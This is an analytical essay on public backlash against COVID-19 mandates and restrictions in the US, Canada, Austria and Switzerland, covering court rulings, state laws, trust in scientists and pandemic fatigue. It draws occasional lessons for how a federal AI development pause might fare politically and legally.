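*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared counties on either side of the borders of states that banned proof-of-vaccination rules in 2021. In the eight weeks after a governor issued a ban by executive order, weekly first doses rose by about 38% to 44% relative to counties across the border. The increase was concentrated in counties with more Trump voters and more vaccine hesitancy. The researchers infer that people who had resisted vaccination under threat of a mandate became more willing once the decision was clearly theirs. That would be evidence of control aversion in actual behavior, but bans passed by legislatures had no significant effect, and neither did all the bans combined. Control aversion alone does not explain why the type of ban should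 matter so much.

Broad mandates probably raised vaccination, although many people resented them. Both findings can be true because the German surveys measured how people felt about a mandate, while the uptake studies counted how many people got vaccinated. A government that judged its policy by the number of doses could easily have missed the resentment.

### The American workplace rule

As president-elect in December 2020, Biden said he did not think vaccination should be mandatory. In September 2021 he announced requirements that would reach tens of millions of workers. The largest was an emergency rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that required workers at businesses with 100 or more employees either to get vaccinated or to take a weekly test and wear a mask. According to *Ethical and Legal Debates on Vaccine Infodemics*, OSHA estimated that the vaccinations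 would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent 250,000 hospitalizations over six months, though it made these estimates before the Omicron variant appeared.

Republican-led states and business groups sued. On January 13, 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three. The majority held that OSHA could regulate dangers that come from work, but that people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. It also said that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". *Ethical and Legal Debates on Vaccine Infodemics* objects that the statute does not limit OSHA to hazards found only at work, and that many employees spend long hours in crowded rooms.

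On the same day, the Court allowed a separate federal mandate for health workers to go ahead. That rule applied to facilities that take money from the government's health insurance programs, and the majority thought Congress had given the health department power to set such conditions. The Court blocked the workplace rule because of limits on OSHA's legal authority. It did not decide whether the rule was good policy, and it left states and private employers free to impose their own mandates. OSHA withdrew the workplace rule before the end of the month.

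Courts could likewise block an AI pause that relied on an agency's new reading of an old statute. The bills now before Congress would avoid this weakness by granting the power explicitly.

The mass resignations that opponents had predicted did not happen at several firms with their own vaccine mandates, according to *Ethical and Legal Debates on Vaccine Infodemics*. One of these firms was United Airlines. About 3,000 of its employees had COVID-19 in mid-January 2022, but its chief executive said that none of the vaccinated ones were in the hospital. Workers who complied only to keep their jobs may still have resented the mandate.

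### Canada's convoy

Canada had exempted truck drivers from its border rules to keep goods moving. On January 15, 2022, it ended the exemption, and unvaccinated Canadian drivers returning from the United States had to quarantine. The United States imposed a similar rule on foreign drivers a week later. Most Canadian truckers were already vaccinated, and the main industry association opposed the protests that followed.

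A convoy of trucks reached Ottawa at the end of January 2022 and occupied the streets around parliament for about three weeks. Many of the protesters were not truckers. They wanted an end to all vaccine mandates and other pandemic restrictions, and some of the organizers wanted to remove the government. Other groups blocked border crossings, including the bridge between Windsor and Detroit, which carries about a quarter of the trade between the two countries. On February 14 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. The act allowed banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Police removed the protesters from the capital within a week.

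The convoy is probably the clearest example from this period of opposition spreading far beyond the people a rule directly burdened. The quarantine rule affected a small group of drivers, but it gave people a chance to protest against two years of restrictions. Polls found that most Canadians opposed the occupation. Even so, Alberta and Saskatchewan announced an end to their vaccine certificates while it was under way. Conservative members of parliament also removed their leader, Erin O'Toole, though they had other complaints against him. His successor, Pierre Poilievre, had supported the truckers. The quarantine rule lasted until October.

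### Austria's general mandate

In November 2021, as hospitals filled up and vaccination lagged behind most of Western Europe, the Austrian government announced a new lockdown and a vaccine mandate for all adults. *An Overview of Strategies to Improve Vaccination Compliance* notes that no other European country went so far. Italy limited its mandate to people over 50 and Greece to people over 60, along with certain professions.

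Tens of thousands of people marched in Vienna, but parliament passed the law on January 20, 2022, by 137 votes to 33. The far-right Freedom Party was the only party to oppose it as a bloc. The law took effect in early February, but police were not to check compliance until mid-March, when people without a vaccination or an exemption would risk fines of up to €3,600.

The government suspended the law a week before checks were due to begin, saying that a mandate was out of proportion to the danger from Omicron, which was milder than Delta. In June it announced that it would scrap the law, under which no one had ever paid a fine. *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* links the withdrawal to growing polarization over the mandate.

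Austria might have dropped the mandate even without the protests, because of Omicron. The variant infected many vaccinated people, which weakened the argument that the unvaccinated were endangering everyone else, and it was less likely than earlier variants to put people in the hospital. The mandate still did political damage and had little benefit. Its opponents campaigned for months against a law that the authorities never enforced, and those who voted for it could not point to lives it had saved. The Freedom Party came first in the national election of September 2024, though immigration and inflation were also prominent issues.

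### The case against mandates and the deaths they averted

Bardosh and colleagues made the broadest academic case against the mandates in *BMJ Global Health* in 2022. They argued that the policies were likely to do more harm than good, though most of the harms would come later or not show up in infection counts. Pressure could make hesitant people more opposed to vaccination, and stigma could push them toward groups that rejected all public health advice. People who lost their jobs or access to public life would suffer real damage. The paper also predicted lower trust in health authorities and lower uptake of other vaccines. It argued that the case for compelling people to get vaccinated to protect others had weakened by 2022, because vaccination did less to prevent transmission and many unvaccinated people had already recovered from an infection.

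A later review of Canadian and international research gives the psychological part of this argument some support, concluding that mandates may reduce trust and people's intention to get vaccinated (McMaster Health Forum, 2024).

Supporters of mandates reply that mandates saved lives. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* describes a study by Oliu-Barton and colleagues, which estimated that certificates prevented 3,979 deaths in France, 1,331 in Italy and 1,133 in Germany. The researchers based these figures on a model of how many people would have got vaccinated without certificates, and they cautioned that their analysis does not establish cause and effect.

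HealthDay's *State-Level COVID-19 Restrictions Helped Save Lives* reports similar evidence from the United States. The economist Christopher Ruhm found that states with vaccine mandates and mask requirements had fewer excess deaths, and that states that prohibited such mandates had more. He estimated that if every state had adopted restrictions like those of the ten strictest, the country's 1.18 million excess deaths over two years would have been 10% to 21% lower. That estimate covers restrictions of every kind and does not isolate the effect of vaccine mandates. Residents of states that imposed mandates were also more cautious in other ways.

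The two sides mostly count different things over different periods. The deaths averted came within months, among people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. The damage Bardosh and colleagues warned of would build up over years, and estimating it requires separating the effect of mandates from everything else that happened during the pandemic. A mandate in the summer of 2021, during the Delta wave, is much easier to defend than one that took effect after Omicron had spread.

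### Spillover to other vaccines

For decades, American schools had required children to have certain vaccines without much partisan conflict. In a 2019 Pew poll, 79% of Republicans said healthy children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. By March 2023 only 57% did, while support among Democrats stayed at about 85%. But 88% of all adults said in both years that the benefits of the vaccine outweighed its risks. As in Germany, most of the new opposition was evidently to the requirement rather than to the vaccine.

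State legislators responded with anti-vaccine bills, and nearly one in ten of those in one dataset became law, according to CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests*. The partisan divide in this legislation remained after the researchers accounted for which party controlled each state's legislature and governor's office.

Florida has tried to go furthest in undoing vaccine mandates. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced with DeSantis's support that he would work to end all of them in the state. WGCU's *Politics turns up the heat on latest plan to strike vaccines* (2026) describes the plan as part of a surge of vaccine skepticism and anti-government feeling since the lockdowns. At a hearing in October 2026, Ladapo argued that public health is stronger when parents decide for themselves than when they comply because they feel they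 have no choice, according to WLRN's *Activists, doctors clash over Florida's proposal to repeal four school vaccine requirements* (2026). He was in effect applying the idea of control aversion to childhood vaccination. Doctors at the hearing replied that dropping a requirement tells parents the vaccine no longer matters, and that children with weak immune systems depend on others getting vaccinated.

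The Republican-controlled legislature has been unwilling to follow him. CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions* explains that state law requires the measles, polio and several other vaccines, so only legislators can remove those requirements. No legislator filed a bill to do so in any of the 2026 sessions. A milder bill to widen exemptions passed the state Senate but failed in the House.

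The administration therefore turned to four vaccines that the health department requires under its own rules: those against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. It published a proposal in August 2026 but at the end of September dropped a plan to let parents opt out on moral or ethical grounds.

Fewer children are getting vaccines that the law still requires. WLRN's *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule* (2026) reports that 88.9% of Florida kindergartners had the MMR vaccine in the 2025–26 school year, down from 94.1% in 2017–18. About 95% of a population must be vaccinated to stop measles from spreading. COVID mandates cannot be the only cause of the fall, because the starting point is before the pandemic. The general loss of confidence in health officials may account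 for more of it than the mandates do.

A backlash against a new AI policy measure could endanger older, more widely accepted ones. If a pause became as divisive as the COVID mandates, opponents might go on to attack lighter rules that had caused little trouble, such as incident reporting.

The four requirements were still in place as of November 2026. Opponents have challenged the repeal before a state administrative judge, who refused the administration's request to limit the number of plaintiffs, according to *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two* (Sexton, 2026). The hearing is due to start on December 14, a few weeks before DeSantis leaves office.

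## Limits on health officials' powers and the fall in trust

Most American pandemic restrictions had ended by the spring of 2022. By then, many state legislatures had passed laws that made such restrictions harder to reimpose, and judges had narrowed officials' emergency powers. Trust in scientists and doctors had also fallen.

### State laws

The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022), which is strongly critical of such laws, counts more than 1,500 bills and 185 new laws between January 2021 and May 20, 2022. The largest group, 61 laws, typically limited how long emergency orders could last or what they could cover, or let the legislature cancel them. Another 60 laws dealt with vaccines, and 10 with masks. Tennessee, for example, allowed mask requirements only during a declared COVID emergency in which the 14-day infection rate had reached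 1,000 per 100,000 residents. Some laws also restricted private businesses. Montana barred employers from discriminating against unvaccinated people, with exceptions for places such as nursing homes.

A smaller group moved power from health officials to elected politicians. In Indiana, the county or city legislature must now approve any local health order that is stricter than the governor's.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, promoted a model bill to restrict governors' emergency powers. Truthout's *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers During Pandemic* reports that this model appears to have inspired dozens of state bills, and that local health officials, busy running the vaccination campaign, had little time for politics.

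Kentucky's Senate Bill 1 and Ohio's Senate Bill 22 are examples of the limits. Republican legislatures passed both in 2021 over governors' vetoes, including one by Ohio's Republican governor.

In Kentucky, an emergency order now lapses after 30 days if it restricts in-person meetings, imposes quarantine, or limits how schools, businesses or places of worship operate. Only the legislature can extend such an order, and it can end the emergency at any time. A governor who closed restaurants in mid-March would need legislators' approval to keep them closed past mid-April, and might have to call a special session to get it.

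Ohio gives its governor longer, with a state of emergency lasting 90 days unless the legislature extends it, but legislators can end it after 30 days. They can also cancel the state health department's orders by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. Local health boards may quarantine only people medically diagnosed with the disease and their direct contacts. Very few people have a diagnosis before a reliable test exists, so local boards could do little early in an outbreak, when precautions might achieve the most.

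The Network argues that such laws will delay urgent decisions and hand them to people without expertise. But a restriction that lasts for months involves choices between health, schooling and livelihoods, and there is a good case for having elected legislators make them. Kentucky's time limit would not have prevented the first month of the 2020 lockdown, which most people supported, but it would have made the restrictions harder to keep after that, when opposition grew. Ohio's quarantine rule is harder to defend, because it applies from the first day.

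Voters have sometimes backed these limits directly. In May 2021 Pennsylvanians narrowly approved a constitutional amendment that ends a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

Counts of the states involved vary with what researchers included. Kaiser Health News counted every state that had permanently weakened public health authority, according to Western Today's *Most states have cut back public health powers amid pandemic*. *Nearly half of all states have now passed laws limiting authority* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022) counted only limits on emergency orders. *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (Platt, Moran-McCabe and colleagues, 2023) also included laws that expanded officials' authority, so its total overstates the backlash.

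| Count | Up to | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Health News | September 2021 | States with laws that permanently weakened public health authority | At least 26 |
| Center for Public Health Law Research | May 2022 | States that limited executive power over health emergency orders | 21 |
| Platt and colleagues | May 2022 | Laws that limited or expanded emergency health authority | 191 laws, in 43 states and the District of Columbia |

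States have kept changing these laws, and some of the newer limits reach well beyond COVID. Idaho's Medical Freedom Act stops governments, employers and schools from requiring almost any treatment, test or vaccine unless federal law requires it, according to Healthbeat's *Idaho’s Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025). A similar bill in Louisiana, with an exception for school requirements, had passed one chamber by April 2026, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *Legislative Round-up* (2026). AzPHA's *View Our PowerPoint Summarizing the 2026 Legislative Session* (2026) reports that a proposed amendment to Arizona's constitution against school vaccine requirements and other disease-control measures failed in 2026.

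Legislators are also introducing fewer vaccine-related bills. AIM's *2025–2026 State Legislative Sessions Report* (2026) counts 463 by June 1, 2026, compared with 668 a year earlier. The total includes bills that support vaccination, so it does not show how much the opposition has weakened.

Some states have strengthened their health departments. New Mexico had temporarily let its own department, instead of a federal advisory committee, set its vaccine requirements, and AIM describes a 2026 bill that made this permanent. By then, people who had opposed pandemic restrictions or doubted vaccines ran federal health policy. Support for giving health officials more power seems to depend partly on who the officials are.

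### Court rulings

Judges at first mostly deferred to governors, relying on a 1905 U.S. Supreme Court decision that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. But in May 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down a stay-at-home order because the health department had not followed the required rule-making procedure. In October the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a 1945 law Governor Whitmer had relied on gave governors too much of the legislature's power.

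The US Supreme Court's first major change concerned religion. In July 2020 it refused to lift Nevada's restrictions on worship, although the dissenting justices pointed out that the state had reopened its casinos (Parmet, 2026, *Reflections and Revisionism*). Amy Coney Barrett then replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and on November 25 the Court ruled the other way in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. New York had limited services to 10 people in the areas with the worst outbreaks and 25 in the next worst, while stores it considered essential had no such limit. The Court blocked the caps by five votes to four because they treated worship more harshly than comparable activities and were stricter than necessary.

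The decision still allowed states to limit gatherings in general. But in *Tandon v. Newsom*, in April 2021, the Court made the test stricter by requiring states to justify a limit on worship if they treat any comparable secular activity more favorably. This makes it risky for a state to exempt businesses it considers essential. Even so, the Network cites analyses from 2020 and 2021 which found that courts had upheld the restrictions in most religious challenges.

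Other rulings concerned how much power Congress had given to agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had banned many evictions under a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In August 2021, the Court ended the ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, saying that Congress must speak clearly to give an agency powers of vast economic and political significance. The Court applied similar reasoning to the OSHA vaccine rule in January 2022. That June, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a case about power plants, it named this principle the major questions doctrine.

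### The powers an AI measure would use

The state health laws would not restrict a federal AI pause, and apart from the limits on governors, few of them are relevant to AI. Kentucky's 30-day limit covers emergency orders that restrict how businesses operate, and it does not seem to depend on the kind of emergency. A Kentucky governor who shut down a data center after a serious AI incident would probably need the legislature's approval to keep it closed for more than 30 days. These limits would not apply to an ordinary AI law passed by a state legislature, because such a law does not rely on emergency powers.

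The federal rulings matter more because they could block a pause that, like the OSHA rule, relied on an old law. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defense, to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Halting training across an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be a much larger demand than reporting. If a president cited the same act to do it, the companies would argue that Congress had never clearly authorized it, and they would probably win. Limits on chip exports are less vulnerable to that argument because Congress has explicitly given the executive branch power over exports.

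Even if Congress passed a pause, its wording would matter, because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If a company disputed whether its model met the Sanders-Casar bill's vague definition of superintelligence, judges would not have to accept the regulator's interpretation.

The religion cases would help AI companies very little. The companies might argue instead that training or releasing a model is protected speech, but the pandemic rulings did not address that question.

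Together, these rulings make it more likely that a lasting AI pause would have to come from Congress. That would make a pause harder to adopt, but it might also make the pause easier to keep, since opponents could not blame it on an unelected official and some of their own representatives would probably have voted for it.

### How far trust fell

Overall trust fell during the pandemic, and the gap between the parties widened. That gap existed before the virus arrived, but the overall fall in confidence in scientists began afterward.

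In a Pew Research Center survey in January 2019, 86% of Americans said they were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, compared with a share in the high 70s in 2016 (Yeager, *The Public’s Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows*). The figure was 87% in 2020 and 73% in 2023, according to *The surprising truth about trust in science*. The fall looks steep partly because it started from a high point, and confidence in 2023 was only a little below its 2016 level.

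The same article describes General Social Survey data from 1973 to 2024. The share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% throughout, but the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. Many people seem to have lost some confidence in scientists without coming to distrust them.

Democrats already trusted scientists more than Republicans did before the pandemic. In the 2019 Pew survey, 43% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists, as SouthGATV's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says* reports. In Gallup's polls, Republicans were slightly more confident in science than Democrats in 1975, by 72% to 67%, but by 2021 45% of Republicans were confident, compared with 79% of Democrats.

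The pandemic widened the partisan gap in confidence in scientists, but Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the gap has been broadly similar in every survey since 2021. Republican confidence is still far below its level in early 2020, but 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 90% of Democrats. Pew also finds that Americans still trust scientists more than business leaders or elected officials.

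Trust in doctors and hospitals seems to have fallen much further. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 24 waves of an online survey covering all 50 states. The share of adults with a great deal of trust fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, according to epocrates. Trust fell across social groups. In 2023 it was lower among women, Black respondents, rural respondents, and people with less income or education. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for partisanship.

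This fall is not directly comparable with Pew's because it is based only on people in the highest category of trust. Someone who moved from "a great deal" to the next answer down would count as a loss here but not in Pew's main figure. The series also begins in April 2020, when many people were publicly applauding hospital workers, so it can't show how much of the fall was a return to normal. The respondents were not a random sample, though this matters less for measuring change in trust than for measuring its level.

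Perlis and colleagues also found that people with more trust had about five times the odds of having been vaccinated against COVID or flu. Distrust may have put people off vaccines, but disliking the vaccines or the mandates may also have led some people to distrust their doctors.

Trust in health agencies has changed with their leadership. In January 2025 the health research group KFF reported falling trust in public health agencies, mostly because of Republican skepticism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary the next month, and KFF later found in its polls that Democrats' trust in the CDC was falling. An agency created to oversee an AI pause could lose one party's trust when the other party took control.

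### Expert error and political attack

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, is the best-known argument that experts caused much of the backlash themselves. Macedo and Lee accuse the experts of claiming more certainty than they had and of excluding people who disagreed.

The first charge depends on what experts had said before the pandemic. *How Did We Fare on COVID-19*, by Macedo and Lee, cites a 2019 World Health Organization report that rated the evidence for nearly all social distancing measures as very low quality. Other plans warned that the measures would mainly burden children and poorer families. In January 2020 Anthony Fauci, who became the public face of the American response, said that shutting things down had not historically had a major effect. Within two months governments had closed much of the world and said they were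 following the science. Macedo and Lee also accuse officials of shading the truth for the public's own good, for example by discouraging masks when health workers were short of them.

The main example of the second charge is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020. Three academics in medicine or epidemiology wrote it, and they wanted people at low risk to live normally and build up immunity while society protected the vulnerable. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, privately called them "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a devastating published rebuttal. YouTube had already removed a video of the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis questioning lockdowns.

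Macedo and Lee also report that stay-at-home orders lasted 73 days on average under Democratic governors and 28 under Republicans. Yet by April 2021, when all adults could get a vaccine, death rates in Republican and Democratic states barely differed after adjustment for age, obesity, urbanization and insurance coverage. Republican-leaning states later had nearly 30% more deaths per person, which Macedo and Lee link to lower vaccination. In their reply to critics, they say that the benefits of the restrictions remain unproven, not that the restrictions achieved nothing. They cite a study of 181 countries that found no clear pattern across nearly 100,000 statistical models.

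Adam Gaffney, a critical care doctor, objects in Boston Review that comparisons between states reveal little because too many other things affected the death rate. He points out that flu and other respiratory viruses nearly disappeared in the first year, so reduced contact must have slowed the coronavirus too. Most Americans had not been infected by the time vaccines arrived, and infections postponed until then were less likely to kill. Macedo and Lee answer that the coronavirus did not disappear, and that measures that stop flu may fail against a much more contagious virus.

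Parmet, a public health law scholar who helped write one of the expert letters the book criticizes, adds that infections cross state lines and that the comparison does not seem to account for how well people complied. The second problem is serious because the phone data from spring 2020 showed that people in both Republican and Democratic counties stayed home, mostly by choice. A comparison of state policies can therefore test whether longer or stricter orders saved additional lives, but not whether distancing itself saved lives.

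Unlike Macedo and Lee, Ruhm (2024), in *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, links stricter rules to fewer deaths. He attributes between half and four fifths of the difference to changes in behavior. But the two years he studied include the period after vaccines arrived, when Macedo and Lee agree that the states diverged. The effect of the 2020 orders alone is still uncertain.

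Researchers studying lockdowns could at least compare deaths across 50 states. An AI pause would probably apply to the whole country and aim to prevent something that had never happened, so its supporters would have even less evidence that it had worked.

Other critics think the book blames the wrong people. Parmet argues that governors, most of them Republicans, decided how strict the rules were, and that many had reopened by the summer of 2020 against expert advice. She also says the book neglects the conservative politicians and media who played down the virus and cast doubt on masks and vaccines. Weitz makes a similar complaint in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid* about the book's treatment of Trump and Republican governors.

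The polls support these critics on the party gap. Democrats and Republicans saw the same reversal on masks and the same failed predictions, yet Republicans lost far more confidence in scientists. Political attacks explain this gap better than experts' errors do, though the two are hard to separate. The errors gave politicians something to attack, and Republicans may have taken the contempt for dissenting scientists as contempt for themselves. Partisanship does not explain all of the fall in trust in doctors, however, which extended across social groups.

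O'Connor and Weatherall also defend the officials by arguing that a decision can turn out badly and still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. In March 2020, officials knew that hospitals in Italy and New York were overflowing. O'Connor and Weatherall add that 80% of Americans approved of the stay-at-home measures in late April, and that only one governor lost office in the first elections after the initial response. This is evidence that voters accepted the decisions, but it doesn't show that the experts had been candid about the uncertainty.

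Supporters of an AI pause would also have to decide how much uncertainty to admit. AI researchers already disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is, so officials could hardly claim that the science was settled. Opponents of a pause would have respected experts on their side from the start.

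## Countries where restrictions kept majority support

The United States had long restrictions and intense party conflict at the same time, so American evidence alone cannot show which of the two caused the backlash. European governments imposed many of the same restrictions under different party systems, and they also faced protests. But in Switzerland, where the public could vote directly on the matter, the protesters' side repeatedly lost.

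### Three votes in Switzerland

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a law passed by parliament if they collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Opponents of the country's COVID-19 law did this three times. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters approve Covid-19 law for third time* (2023), citizens of no other country have been able to vote on laws for managing the pandemic.

The first vote, in June 2021, was on whether to keep parliament's 2020 law, which authorized financial aid and gave the government some emergency powers. The second, in November 2021, was on amendments from that March, which expanded financial aid, improved contact tracing and created the legal basis for the COVID certificate, according to KTVZ's *Swiss voters approve government’s pandemic response in referendum* (2021). By November people needed a certificate to eat inside a restaurant. In June 2023, more than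 a year after the government had lifted its last restrictions, people voted on whether to extend parts of the law until mid-2024. The Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* (2023) gives the risk of a dangerous new variant as the reason for the extension.

| Vote | Question | Yes | Turnout | Where the no side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Keep the 2020 law? | 60.2% | About 60% | Several mostly rural cantons in central and eastern Switzerland |
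| November 2021 | Keep the March 2021 amendments, including the certificate? | 62.0% | 65.7% | Schwyz and Appenzell Innerrhoden |
| June 2023 | Extend parts of the law to mid-2024? | 61.9% | 42.5% | Schwyz, Appenzell Innerrhoden and Obwalden |

The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* records 23 cantons in favor of the COVID-19 act and 3 against in 2023. IamExpat's *Switzerland says yes to Climate, OECD and COVID-19 acts* (2023) names the three, which are all small and German-speaking. Le News' *Swiss vote results on company tax, climate and Covid-19 laws* (2023) describes relatively small differences between French and German speakers in that day's votes, so language was not the main divide.

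These results are weaker evidence of support for restrictions than they look. The 2021 votes combined restrictions with financial aid, so someone who disliked the certificate might still have voted yes to keep the aid for businesses. Closures and mask rules rested mainly on an older epidemics law, so a no vote would not have ended them. Swiss rules were also milder than those of some neighbors, as the federal government never imposed a general stay-at-home order. In 2023 no restrictions were in force, so a yes vote imposed no immediate burden. The November 2021 vote is the best test of the three, because the certificate was then part of daily life and the campaign was largely about it.

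The share of votes against the law stayed at 38% between November 2021 and June 2023, although turnout fell. About 25% of all eligible voters voted no in the first vote and about 16% in the second, which suggests that opponents lost interest roughly as fast as everyone else. If only the majority had lost interest, the no share should have grown. However, the 2023 ballot also included a climate law and a corporate tax, and some people may have voted mainly because of those.

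Switzerland did have a backlash. Mass-Voll and the Friends of the Constitution, two citizens' movements that objected mainly to the certificate and the contact-tracing app, forced the 2023 vote. Thousands of people had marched against the certificate in the autumn of 2021. The right-wing People's Party, the country's largest, campaigned for a no vote in 2023, while every other party backed a yes. Swiss voters do not always defer to the authorities on disease, and in 1882 they rejected a national law against epidemics.

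### What a direct vote does for the losers

A direct vote might reduce a minority's sense of grievance. Opponents of a rule often believe that most people secretly agree with them, and an official count makes that belief hard to maintain. Being able to force a vote also gives angry people an alternative to blocking streets. But a campaign keeps the opposition organized, and losing may convince its members that the majority is willing to mistreat them.

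Opponents' reactions to losing the 2023 vote are some evidence for both possibilities. Jean-Luc Addor, a People's Party member of parliament, told Swiss radio that 40% of the population was still against the law and complained that the government could revive what he called a discriminatory health pass. Roland Bühlmann, co-chair of the Friends of the Constitution, was disappointed and said there might be a fourth vote if the government extended the measures again. Neither man had changed his mind, but in the remarks Swissinfo reports, both accepted the count, and Bühlmann threatened another vote.

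Swiss opponents of vaccine mandates returned to the ballot in June 2024 with an initiative to write a right to physical integrity into the constitution. According to The Swiss Times' *Three-quarters majority rejects stop vaccination initiative* (2024), 73.7% of voters and every canton rejected it. The contrast with Canada, where truckers and their supporters occupied the capital, suggests that referendums may help settle such disputes. However, the Swiss have used them for this purpose for well over a century, and a country without that habit might not get the same result from a single vote.

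### The early rise in trust

Governments elsewhere in Western Europe also gained support at the start of the pandemic. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) compares people who answered a survey before their country locked down with people who answered it afterwards. The survey, which happened to be under way when lockdowns began, covered 15 countries and ran from March 2 to April 3, 2020, according to King's College London's *Paper reveals impact of Covid-19 on trust in governments*. People who answered after their country locked down expressed more trust in the government, more satisfaction with democracy and a greater intention to vote for the party in power.

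Blais, Bol and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19 lockdowns*, concluded that people understood the need for strict measures and rewarded governments for them, at least in the short term. But infections were rising quickly in the same weeks, so fear of the virus might have raised trust even without a lockdown. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) uses a Dutch household survey from March 2020 to separate the effects of the lockdown and the outbreak, and attributes the rise in trust to the outbreak's intensity. On this account, anxious people cling to whatever institutions they have and stop judging them critically. Such support is likely to fade as people become less afraid.

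Support faded in several places. In New Zealand, the rise in support among opposition voters lasted about one to two months, according to *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*. For *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen interviewed people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States three times, beginning in April 2020. Support for the political system fell across the four countries as a whole, and it fell more among people who increasingly felt burdened by the pandemic. Support for democracy itself held up, and the researchers found no sign that people had become less willing to support one another.

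Results vary by country and question. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of this research, describes the evidence on support for democracy as highly varied and cites an Italian study in which people closer to the disease judged democracy more harshly. Trust did rise early on, but that is poor evidence of how people felt after a year of restrictions.

### Pandemic fatigue

Pandemic fatigue is people's growing sense, the longer restrictions last, that they can't keep complying. The British government delayed its first lockdown partly because it expected people to tire of the rules within weeks, and critics said there was no evidence that they would. The World Health Organization later defined fatigue as a loss of motivation. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, define it instead as exhaustion from the burden of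 complying. By their definition, a man who ignores the rules because he isn't afraid of the virus lacks motivation but isn't fatigued, while someone very frightened of it may still be fatigued after months of isolation.

Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed 49,116 people in Denmark, Sweden, Britain, the United States, Italy, France, Germany and Hungary between September 2020 and July 2021, with about 500 people per country in each round. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that they could not keep up with the coronavirus restrictions for much longer. Answers to this single question match a longer fatigue questionnaire only moderately well, but they were most strongly related to loneliness, as one would expect if they reflected the strain of staying away from other people.

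On a scale from 0 to 100, fatigue rose by about 5.8 points every six months, even when restrictions and deaths stayed the same. It was also 3.3 points higher when rules were about 25 points stricter on a 100-point index, and long unbroken periods of strict rules were especially tiring. Fatigue fell by 2.2 points for roughly every ten additional daily deaths per million people, apparently because people found the same rules easier to bear when they could see the reason for them.

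All of these changes are small. The fear in Britain that the public would tire of restrictions within weeks was wrong, and in most of the eight countries fatigue had leveled off by about April 2021.

To see how fatigue affected political views, Jørgensen and colleagues first compared the most and least fatigued respondents. These groups differ in many other ways, so the researchers then looked at people who had answered more than once and checked how each person's views changed when their fatigue changed. The table gives both results in points on a 100-point scale.

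| View | Most fatigued compared with least fatigued people | The same person going from least to most fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| The government's response is too extreme | +39.5 | +11.6 |
| Worry about one's democratic rights | +36.2 | +9.3 |
| The government is hiding important information about the virus | +29.1 | +3.1 |
| Support for protests against government policy | About +27 | +8.7 |
| Distrust of the government | +14.2 | +3.8 |
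| The country needs a strong leader | −3.7 | −1.4, not distinguishable from zero |

The estimates in the second column are much smaller, but they are much better evidence that fatigue caused the discontent, because a person's lasting temperament or politics cannot explain them. Someone who went from no fatigue to the maximum would become about 9 points more favorable to protests and 4 points more distrustful of the government, and few people changed that much. About half of the people interviewed repeatedly were Danish. Another change in people's lives, such as losing a job, could also have raised both fatigue and discontent.

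The connection between fatigue and discontent was broadly similar in all eight countries, so Americans worn out by restrictions evidently resented them without prompting from their parties. *The psychological burden of the COVID-19 pandemic is associated with anti-systemic attitudes* (Bartusevičius, Bor and colleagues, 2021) is consistent with this. In its surveys from the first months of the pandemic, people who felt more burdened were more hostile to the political system and more willing to consider political violence, though few people held such attitudes. The United States was the only country where the burden was also linked to taking part in violence, around that summer's Black Lives Matter protests and the counter-protests.

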